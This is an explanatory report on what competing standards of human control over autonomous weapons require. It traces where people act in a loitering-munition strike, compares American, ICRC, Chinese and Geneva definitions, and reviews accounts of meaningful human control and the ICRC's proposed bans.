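# What competing standards of human control over autonomous weapons actually require

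## Where a human can act in the use of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. Identifying means finding a possible target, selecting means choosing it, and engaging means applying force to it. States still dispute the exact definition, but the idea is old and does not depend on artificial intelligence. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts mines among such weapons, along with some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find a target) and the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. One of those guns, the American Phalanx, entered service in 1980. According to Sari (2026), it runs the whole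 cycle from search to confirming the kill without operator input.

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, the set of characteristics (heat, shape, radar signal) it treats as a target. The person who switches the weapon on therefore does not pick the particular object it will hit, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike.

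Governments, campaigners and the ICRC agree that people should stay in charge of autonomous weapons but disagree about what that means. Much of the disagreement is about timing, because a person can shape an attack years before it happens or in its last second.

### One attack from design to shutdown

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to stop enemy supply convoys on a country road. The case is invented, but most of the conditions on the road come from a sample convoy strike in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). It is a harder case than most current uses. According to the ICRC, militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an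 operator watching, though the range of targets is widening.

The designer acts first. She writes the target profile, which might specify the length, outline and engine heat of a military cargo truck. She also decides what the operator will see on the screen, whether an abort command exists, and how long the munition can stay in the air. A Just Security series that divides the people involved into designers, commanders and operators lists training data, software architecture and interface design among the decisions made at this stage. These decisions constrain everyone who comes later. One of the compendium's adverse conditions is that military cargo trucks resemble civilian freight vehicles. If the profile cannot distinguish the two, a commander can choose a road that carries no freight, but he cannot make the munition better at telling them apart.

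Testers then decide which conditions, such as cloud, smoke, jamming and ordinary traffic, the munition must cope with before anyone relies on it. Next, a reviewing official assesses whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to review every new weapon in this way. The official can reject the munition, send it back, or clear it with conditions. The ICRC believes a weapon should always fail the review if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and compares using such a weapon to firing blind. It has in mind especially systems that keep learning after activation.

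If the munition passes, senior officials decide whether to field it, and with what manuals and training. A Hoover Institution analysis describes human control as greatest in the political decisions and early research, and the system as most autonomous at the time of use. The people involved early do have the most options, but they know nothing about this road or this convoy, and most of those options are gone by the time people with that knowledge are involved.

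Months or years later, a commander chooses the munition over an artillery strike or a patrol and sets the stretch of road, the hours and the number of munitions. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that this choice and the planning behind it are essential to constraining the use of force, and that the debate wrongly pictures the weapon as a single entity operating in a vacuum. The quality of the choice depends on what the commander can find out. In the compendium's favourable version, several sensors have tracked the convoy since its departure and civilian traffic is light. In the adverse version, cloud interrupts the surveillance, nobody has confirmed how many vehicles there are, and civilian cars are driving among the trucks near a canal bridge. The time available also matters. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* distinguishes deliberate targeting, which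 may allow time for rigorous analysis, from dynamic targeting, which may not.

There is some evidence that work at this stage saves lives. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, studied the international force in Afghanistan. From 2009, the force changed its procedures so that planners first established what normal civilian activity looked like in a place. The data suggested fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to the missions. CNA concludes that human control over autonomous weapons will also work best if it is exercised across the whole targeting process. The Afghan case supports the value of planning, but people were still choosing the targets there, so it does not show that planning can replace a person at the trigger.

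Then an operator launches the munition, after which a strike can happen without further human action. Lawyers disagree about whether the attack begins with this activation or only when a truck sets off the munition's sensors. The ICRC argues that it begins with activation. It reasons that the law calls for human assessment of an attack, and that this assessment can only come before activation because the weapon needs no human afterwards. It also cites as precedent the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

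This is the ICRC's reading, not settled law. If it is correct, whoever launches the munition must judge beforehand every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes such as a bus turning onto the road. Nobody can do that unless the area, hours and types of target are narrowly limited.

Over the road, the munition identifies vehicles that fit the profile, selects one and dives. Soldiers call the sequence that ends in an attack a kill chain. Engineers can automate its parts one at a time. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists several: acquiring and tracking possible targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking them, timing the shot and homing in on the target. This munition automates all of them. If the designer provided a video link and an abort command, and the enemy is not jamming them, the operator can still call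 off the dive. Otherwise, humans influence the attack only through choices the designer and the commander made beforehand.

An operator can also end the operation by recalling or switching off a munition that has found no target, provided the link still works. If the link has failed, only a timer or a self-destruct mechanism can stop the munition, so the decision rests with the designer. After a strike, the commander looks at what it hit and decides whether to order another.

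### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for all this is a set of three labels. A person *in the loop* must approve each engagement. A person *on the loop* watches and can stop it. With the person *out of the loop*, the weapon runs without either approval or supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, use five levels, which fit the labels like this:

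| Level | The program | The person | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack | In the loop |
| 3 | Selects targets | Must approve before the attack | In the loop |
| 4 | Selects and engages targets | Supervises, can override and abort | On the loop |
| 5 | Selects and attacks according to goals set earlier | Does nothing further | Out of the loop |

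The scale makes finer distinctions than the labels, but it still records only which actions a human must take. In the convoy example, suppose one operator is in the loop. She gets a still image with a box drawn round a truck, has eight seconds to approve or refuse the strike, and cannot see what is driving behind the truck. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. A commander in the next valley is out of the loop. He has watched the convoy he is targeting for an hour, knows that the road is closed to civilians, and launches a munition with no data link that can search two kilometres of road for ten minutes. He knows far more than she does about what will be hit, but she can refuse the strike, while he can do nothing if a bus breaks through the roadblock. The labels don't show how much a person knows or whether they can change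 the outcome, so a rule that only required a human "in the loop" would allow her strike and prohibit his regardless of these differences.

### Three rules of war and whom they bind

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict, and three of its rules recur in arguments about autonomous weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues take the wording of these rules from the ICRC's study of customary law, according to which all three apply both in civil wars and in wars between states.

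Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. For example, an army's supply truck is a lawful target, but a civilian truck of the same make carrying furniture is not.

Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Destroying one truck of tinned food would not justify killing a busload of people beside it. The answer is less obvious if the target is a column of trucks carrying ammunition and the attack would damage the canal bridge, and somebody has to weigh the harm against the advantage.

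The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to avoid harming them, or at least to minimize the harm. For example, an attacker might wait until a convoy has left a village before striking it, or use a different weapon.

All three rules bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* reproduces a summary by the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons, which lists as a possible point of consensus that IHL places its obligations on these actors and "not machines". The ICRC gives the reasons. States and armed groups are abstractions, so the law takes effect only through what people decide and do, and some provisions name those people, as with the duties of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The judgements also involve values, and a sensor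 cannot measure whether harm is "excessive". Finally, the people who make the judgements remain answerable for them, whereas a munition cannot be held answerable.

The commander who sends a munition, rather than the munition itself, complies with IHL or breaks it, however accurate the munition is. To comply, he needs to know enough about what it will do. The Bundestag research service's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) records the argument by defenders of autonomous weapons that machines may be faster, more precise and less prone to error than soldiers. They may be right in some settings, but better results would not remove the commander's duty. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, as long as a person judges whether those tasks are good enough for the particular attack.

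### The Geneva talks and the three standards

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, which in practice lets any one of them block a decision. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the Group adopted a set of "elements of an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at the treaty's review conference in November backed negotiating a binding protocol, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties replaced it with "elaborate". The Group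 now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and the states have put off deciding whether it will be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

Three competing phrases describe the human role. "Meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that shares its name with the treaty article on legal review and has promoted the phrase since 2013. The ICRC and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also use it. "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" is the United States standard, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Group's September text uses "control and human judgement". No state blocked this wording, but some accepted it without enthusiasm. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting that it preferred the earlier version but could support the new one.

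Phrases this short can hide large differences, so it helps to put the same four questions to each.

*Who must exercise control?* Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the draft of the September text for requiring a "responsible chain of command", so that a human can assess whether using the weapon is lawful. A chain of command includes the commander and the operator, but not normally an engineer at the company that wrote the target profile.

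In 2025 the Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, asked states whether IHL always requires direct human control during selection and engagement, or whether people can sometimes exercise that control earlier. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* prints his questions. Türkiye has since said, in another United Nations transcript, that it does not read the agreed text as requiring constant direct control in every phase. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* makes the same point from a military perspective, criticising proposals like Article 36's for neglecting the judgement that people exercise before activation.

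Humans could control the weapon, each strike, the effects on the ground or the operation as a whole. Networks make it harder to specify what is being controlled. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that where many sensors and launchers share data, the part that finds the target and the part that fires may change from one engagement to the next, so people can't always say in advance which combination makes up the weapon.

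Russia told the September preparatory meeting for the review conference that states should choose their own forms and methods of control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). If each state also judges its own compliance, outsiders have little basis for checking it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges states to keep the requirement to test these weapons in realistic and variable conditions. An inspector could in principle read the test records if a state agreed to show them, but it is much harder to establish afterwards what a commander understood about the road at launch.

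## Which weapons the standards cover

A rule about human control applies only to the weapons that fit the definition attached to it. According to the United Nations' transcript of the debate, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), France told the Geneva experts in August 2026 that international humanitarian law (IHL) still governs the use of weapons outside their definition. That is right, but anything a control standard requires beyond IHL does not apply to those weapons. A state that dislikes the standard can therefore argue for a narrower definition instead of opposing the standard itself.

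The loitering munition on the convoy road finds, chooses and hits trucks by itself. It may still not count as autonomous under the American and Geneva definitions, because the commander chose the convoy.

### Four definitions

Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of an autonomous weapon system to the American directive of 2012. The current version, quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers any system that can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after activation. Operator-supervised weapons, which have a person on the loop, also fall under this definition. According to the American description quoted in Heller (2023), operators can override these weapons, but the weapons select and engage targets without further input.

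A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The American standard on human judgment also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so the label mainly affects whether senior officials must review the weapon.

The ICRC (2026) uses a similar definition, weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, but applies it more widely. It has no separate category for weapons sent against a chosen group of targets, and it includes mines. Many states at the Geneva talks would leave mines out. The United States has pointed out that another CCW protocol already regulates them, and Sari argues that a mine does not select targets because it only reacts to whatever sets it off.

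China's definition is far narrower. A working paper it gave the Group in 2022 separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and lists five traits of the unacceptable ones: they carry enough means to kill, no human intervenes at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill and maim regardless of conditions, situation and target, and they learn from their surroundings until their abilities exceed what people expected. If a weapon must have all five traits to count as unacceptable, an abort command would be enough to take the convoy munition off the list. It is hard to think of a weapon with all five that any army would want to buy, so China could support a ban on such weapons and give up very little.

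The Group defines lethal autonomous weapon systems in paragraph 25 of its September report. It calls its wording a "characterization", partly because states did not want to settle a legal definition before negotiating anything. As EJIL: Talk! quotes it, such a system combines at least one weapon with technological components "operating together", and the combination "is capable of" carrying out all three targeting steps "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

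| Definition | What the weapon does by itself | Must it be able to kill? | What takes a weapon out |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, autonomous | Selects and engages | No | An operator selects the target or specific group, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous |
| ICRC | Selects and engages | No | A person intervenes in selecting or engaging |
| Geneva, paragraph 25 | Identifies, selects and engages | Yes | The attackers determine the specific target or specific group |
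| China, "unacceptable" | Carries out its entire task | Yes | The lack of any one trait, such as being unstoppable, if all five are necessary |

### The wording of paragraph 25

Earlier drafts required a closer connection between the parts than "operating together". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. On 31 August 2026 the chair proposed the simpler wording, which Britain preferred because functional integration had no agreed definition. The chair said the meaning was the same.

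Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, disputed this in his October article for EJIL: Talk!. Under the old wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. But the station does operate together with the battery in an ordinary sense. Sari argues that engineers normally design functionally integrated parts for each other, whereas things can operate together in a much looser arrangement. The delegates also understood the change differently. The United Arab Emirates thought the old phrase was technically more precise, while Pakistan accepted the new one on the understanding that it covers components spread across separate units.

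The definition uses the words "is capable of". India had proposed "designed to" instead, and China wanted to limit the text to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". China worried that a munition meant only to light up a battlefield might hit someone and so fall under the definition. The chair answered with the example of the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be an excellent anti-tank gun. Armies use weapons in ways their designers never intended, and intentions are hard to establish. Before the Group adopted the paragraph, the chair put on record that capability governs all of it, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters, as another United Nations transcript shows.

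Sari thinks this makes the definition so broad that, read literally, it could cover individual sensors simply because they can help find a target. This seems too strong, since the sentence is about what the combination can do, and a radar alone cannot kill anyone. It is harder to answer his more modest point that a radar that might feed an autonomous weapon could count as a component of one, and a state might then have to include it in a legal review. He says it is unclear whether the Group intended that.

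Countries disagreed over the phrase "loss of life" because it might exclude weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. South Korea and others wanted a reference to lethal force in the opening sentence. Panama asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon took off a civilian's leg without killing him. Switzerland asked what supporters of the phrase hoped to exclude, and Brazil suggested "physical force" instead.

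The compromise relies on a sub-paragraph that covers a system even when a particular use only injures people or damages objects. Pakistan pointed out that without this provision, nobody could classify a weapon until it had been fired. A munition that wrecks an empty truck is therefore still covered if it could have killed a driver. A device that can only disable equipment seems not to be covered, although the ICRC's definition could include it.

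**"A human being operating the system."** Suppose a gun defends a ship automatically while a sailor watches with her hand near the off switch. The gun can fire without her, so if the definition depends on what the weapon can do, it still covers the gun. The American category of operator-supervised weapons leads to the same result. Czechia was uneasy about this and asked the Group not to treat air defences and similar systems as automatically covered.

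The phrase also leaves open who counts as operating the system. An intelligence analyst who confirms a target from a distant headquarters has intervened, but may never have touched the weapon. American policy defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which does little to settle whether the analyst is one.

### A chosen group or a class of targets

Whether the definition covers the convoy munition depends on a different part of the paragraph. A system falls outside the definition when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Sari's working paper shows that this exclusion entered the draft in March 2026, when it covered only "the specific target(s)". By June it also covered groups.

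The effect of that change depends on what counts as a group, since "enemy tanks" is a group in ordinary English. Bangladesh and others therefore preferred "a group of specific targets", which would require a person to determine each member. The chair refused because the word "group" would then add nothing. Instead, on the last evening, he recorded an understanding that a specific group is one the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A system still meets the definition if the attackers name only a category or class and the system determines which objects within it to attack.

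This understanding covers the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, because its operator chooses a class of targets, hostile radars. The Harpy searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signals and dives on a match. The understanding also undermines an argument Britain made in 2018, when it suggested that the Phalanx gun detects targets within parameters people have set but does not select them by its own reasoning. Under paragraph 25, human-set parameters do not by themselves exclude a weapon.

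The convoy munition is harder to classify. Its commander has watched one particular convoy for an hour, so he seems to have identified a specific formation. But the target profile describes military cargo trucks in general, and the munition cannot distinguish this convoy's trucks from other military cargo trucks. The chair's understanding refers to what the attackers determined, so the strike probably falls outside the definition. That is reasonable if no other truck can enter the two kilometres of road during the ten-minute search. If the search lasted six hours, the commander's choice would be a poor guide to what the munition would hit.

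Brazil and Ireland raised this problem, and the chair proposed that the attackers should also have to determine "the moment of engagement". Britain, Singapore and India objected that people firing ordinary missiles often cannot do that. Türkiye warned that the change would bring loitering munitions and fire-and-forget weapons into the definition even when a person had chosen the target. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, and the United States "the timing of the attack". The chair later recorded an understanding that specifies who must choose the group but not how long that choice remains valid.

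### How much a semi-autonomous weapon can do

American policy had already made much the same distinction. A weapon can do a good deal by itself after launch and still count as semi-autonomous, provided an operator has selected the target or target group.

A weapon can pick its own aim point, the exact place on the target where it will strike. A missile fired at a known air-defence radar may detect the radar's emissions and correct its course. In Sari's view, the missile is improving its accuracy, not selecting a target, because it does not choose between possible targets.

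Some missiles find their target only after launch. The United States told the Group in 2025 that an operator generally fires such a missile when he "anticipates" that it will lock on to the target he intends to strike. Whether the missile is semi-autonomous thus depends partly on what the operator expects. If he widens the search area until the same missile could lock on to any vehicle of the right type, then, as Sari notes, it begins to select targets as the Harpy does.

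The weapon can also choose among the members of a group. An operator might select a formation of ten tanks and let the weapon choose which to hit. American policy gives the examples of a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) takes the repeated "particular" to suggest that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but the policy does not specify how tightly an operator must define the group.

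Tan describes a difficult case in which aerial reconnaissance finds a tank formation and a brigade launches a drone swarm at it twenty minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks that letting the drones search the area for single tanks would arguably break the connection to the operator's judgment. The operator selected the formation, but it no longer exists, and a drone may be unable to tell its tanks from others nearby. The Geneva exclusion has the same difficulty, since the chair also used a formation as his example.

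The American text defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only selected targets, whereas the chair in Geneva refused to make purpose the test. This difference could matter a lot, for example with a munition that can search for any tank but whose manual tells crews to use it only against formations they have identified. An American official could call it semi-autonomous because of the manual. Under the Geneva text, its capability would bring it within the opening sentence of paragraph 25, and it would fall outside only when the attackers had actually determined the group of targets.

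### Whether the Pentagon needs new definitions

Tan wrote in July 2026, when the Pentagon had 90 days to review and update its directive and a dispute with the AI company Anthropic had drawn wider attention to the subject. He opposes an overhaul and wants the Pentagon to keep its categories, explain how they apply to existing weapons and clarify how to treat borderline cases of a "specific target group". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* similarly argued before the 2023 revision that the directive needed updating but not a broad rewrite. It also criticized officials for starting to use terms such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems" without defining them.

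Clarification would probably be enough for the scattered tanks. The Pentagon could say, for instance, that a group stops being specific once the weapon can no longer distinguish its members from other vehicles. But Tan also mentions AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, and future networks in which most of the autonomy may lie outside the weapon itself. These are a bigger problem for his position because the American categories apply to weapon systems, and a clearer definition of target groups would not help an official determine where one weapon system ends.

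### A network that finds, confirms and fires

Suppose a commander switches on a network of drones and a launcher. A high-flying drone spots a truck, and a second drone with a thermal camera confirms that it matches the target profile. Software then sends the position to the launcher, thirty kilometres away, which fires. Nobody has done anything since the commander switched the network on. According to Heller, a simpler version already exists in Ukraine's Punisher drones, which can attack without human intervention when they work with a smaller reconnaissance drone.

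Under the American definition, the answer depends on whether the weapon system is the whole network or each of its parts. The network selects and engages targets, so it is autonomous. But the launcher only fires at coordinates it receives, as launchers have done for decades, and the drones carry no weapons, so an official who classified each part separately might find none of them autonomous. The ICRC's definition raises the same question, though its emphasis on selecting and engaging without human intervention favours treating the network as one weapon.

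Paragraph 25 fits this case better, because the drones, software and launcher are components operating together that can kill without an operator's intervention. The looseness that Sari criticises is useful here, since a state could not escape the definition by putting the sensor and the missile on different vehicles. China's 2022 list would not cover the network if the commander could switch it off.

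If a soldier at the launcher must press a button before it fires, she has arguably selected an individual target in American terms, which makes the network semi-autonomous. The drones and software might then count as decision support, tools that inform a person's decision without applying force themselves. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, read an earlier Geneva draft as excluding such tools, and Australia said in August that it did not understand the text as meant to cover them. But if the software could also fire without her, the network would still have the capability that paragraph 25 describes. It would fall outside that paragraph only if pressing the button amounts to determining the target, which is doubtful if she sees only a set of coordinates.

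Paragraph 25 is still difficult to apply to the changing membership that Sari points to, since a different drone may confirm the next truck and a different launcher may fire. In practice, the officials who carry out legal reviews could approve both drones, the software and the launcher separately without anyone having reviewed the combination that eventually kills someone.

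## Meaningful human control

The campaigners' standard for what users of autonomous weapons must do grew out of a promise by the British government. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

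The promise and the note can both be true because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing. Article 36 instead asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed three minimum requirements. The people planning and launching an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, and the weapon's effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people planning and launching it must also be accountable for the outcome.

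The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread quickly, often shortened to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that people were using the shorter version for control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks, and urged them to specify which they meant.

### Why control needs content

Article 36 (2016) bases the requirement on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding what is happening, does not really control the weapon. "Meaningful" stands for whatever control requires beyond a human's presence.

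This argument shows that a threshold exists but not where it lies. It also relies on a widespread opinion. Someone who cares only about results could reject the first premise, and would then have no reason to worry about the person at the button as long as the computer is usually right.

The same paper's second argument starts from the law. IHL requires people to judge each attack, but an attack can include several strikes on several objects, and the law doesn't specify how large it can be. Suppose a commander treated a month-long search of a province by a hundred drones as one attack. He would make a single judgement about the expected results of the whole search, even though many of the strikes might be unlawful if considered individually. Article 36 worries that autonomy will stretch the concept of an attack in this way until the human judgement means very little. It would therefore not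 let a machine move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

The ICRC, by contrast, counts each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack. It also treats an attack as starting when the weapon is activated, so one activation can start many attacks at once.

### What the main accounts would check

In its 2016 paper, Article 36 proposes four elements of control. First, the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so an inspector would look at how the weapon behaves in tests, what happens when it fails, and whether its users understand it. Second, users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the place, including which objects match the target profile, even those the commander does not want to hit. Third, a person must make a timely judgement and activate the weapon, and for longer operations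 somebody may need to be able to stop it. Fourth, accountability should extend beyond the commander to the people who made and maintained the technology and supplied the information.

All this limits the area and duration of an operation. In equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer search makes the outcome less predictable, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's intentions may change. But a large area of sea can be easier to understand than a small area of land.

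Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) uses the example of sensor-fused munitions such as the SMArt 155. A commander positions the search area shortly before launch, and the munition strikes the first object there that matches the target profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. If the area is small and the search is short, the commander can find out whether the area also contains a tractor, a lorry or a school bus, whose engines might match too.

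Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that few people object to. They considered soldiers entering a building, a pilot firing at an aircraft he cannot see, and the automatic defences that at least 30 countries use against incoming missiles and rockets. From these cases they derived three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
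- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

This standard does not require an abort command, so a pilot who cannot recall a missile still controls its use if he knows how it will behave. He can rely on the planners and lawyers who chose the target, but he remains responsible for his own part. However, accepted practices will tend to meet a standard derived from them. CNAS (2015), which published the paper, told states that these ideas help to explain control over weapons that are not autonomous, but took no view on whether states should adopt the concept.

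Both accounts would require checking what people know and do. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what it means to be in control of something. They borrow from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Recognizing reasons is not enough, since someone with a severe phobia of going outside may see every reason to help a person lying in the street and still be unable to leave the house. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply Fischer and Ravizza's idea to people and machines acting together and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

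The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. This applies to what the system would do in other circumstances as well as to what it does. For example, it would have to register whether there were children at the target, and in either case act as those people's reasons require. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow behind the wolves, so it gave the right answers only until it was shown a husky in the snow. An inspector could test a weapon for this by changing one important fact at a time and checking whether its behaviour changes appropriately.

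The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes avoiding such "responsibility gaps" as the purpose of the concept.

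On this account, a commander can control a weapon without being near it or making a decision just before it strikes. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify in general whose reasons a system must track, so two inspectors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the system meets the standard. They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful human control over it, because the weapon does what he wants and he is clearly to blame.

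*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, offers measures that an officer could write into an order. Some limit the weapon, for example by restricting its targets, area, running time and number of munitions, or by making it shut down outside set boundaries. Others limit the environment, for example by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or putting up barriers and warning signs on land. The rest concern how people and the machine interact, including supervision, training and the ability to intervene.

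Supervision can require many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for how many people it takes to oversee a system safely:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

In this formula, N<sub>h</sub> is the number of humans, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need twenty-one. An army that buys a swarm to reduce staffing is unlikely to follow the formula.

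The measures serve a requirement that users be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the particular place and exercise judgement and intent in the particular attack. The report adds that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. This is stricter than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which a designer could satisfy.

| Account | Whose understanding counts | Must someone be able to stop the weapon after launch? |
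|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Those who plan and decide on the attack | Perhaps, if it operates for a long time |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Operators, who may rely on others for parts of the decision | No |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | At least one person involved in design or use | Not as a separate requirement |
| Boulanin and colleagues | The users, at the point of use | Where necessary |

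### The ICRC's proposed bans and limits

The phrase still appears in the title of the ICRC's November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). But the organisation's treaty proposals do not depend on a definition of "meaningful", because they name the weapons and uses that states should ban or restrict. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) stresses that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons.

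The ICRC would turn its test for legal reviews into a treaty ban on weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The ban would cover use as well as design. A munition that is predictable in an empty desert may not be predictable in fog or under jamming, and the ban would forbid a commander to use it where they cannot foresee its effects. The ICRC is also doubtful about complex swarms, whose behaviour emerges from the interaction of their members, because a commander could know only the probabilities of different outcomes. Artillery shells scatter too, so knowing only probabilities can't be the whole problem. Much therefore depends on the meaning of "sufficiently", which the ICRC does not quantify.

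It would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Its working paper of August 2026 proposes prohibiting weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This prohibition resembles the ban on anti-personnel mines. It would not cover a weapon that identifies a tank and kills the crew inside.

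The main reason is that a person's legal protection can change within seconds and depends on things that sensors are bad at detecting. Soldiers who are wounded, unconscious or surrendering are protected from attack, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states take a white flag as a surrender and others as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down his rifle to raise his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. With civilians, the weapon might have to infer a motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell for his own profit keeps his protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft.

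The ICRC adds that using such weapons in large numbers could leave no survivors, which may violate the rule against denying quarter. It says it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of violations. This does not rule out a lawful use, perhaps against a position that no civilian can reach, though even there the defenders could surrender.

All other autonomous weapons would face restrictions on types of target and on the duration, area and scale of operation. Armies could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The weapons would need effective human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation or, where necessary, a mechanism that destroys or disables them.

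The permitted targets would be *military objectives by nature*. Under IHL, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A warship qualifies by its nature. A hill may qualify by its location, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross by its purpose, and a hotel by its use while soldiers are staying there.

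The ICRC explains the difference with the example of a civilian bus that may be a lawful target while an army temporarily uses it to transport personnel. A commander might activate a weapon that searches for such buses, and the army might return this one to its owner before the strike. The bus would still match the target profile because its shape and engine heat would be the same, but it would now be full of civilian passengers. A tank is much less likely to change status in this way and is easier to distinguish from civilian vehicles.

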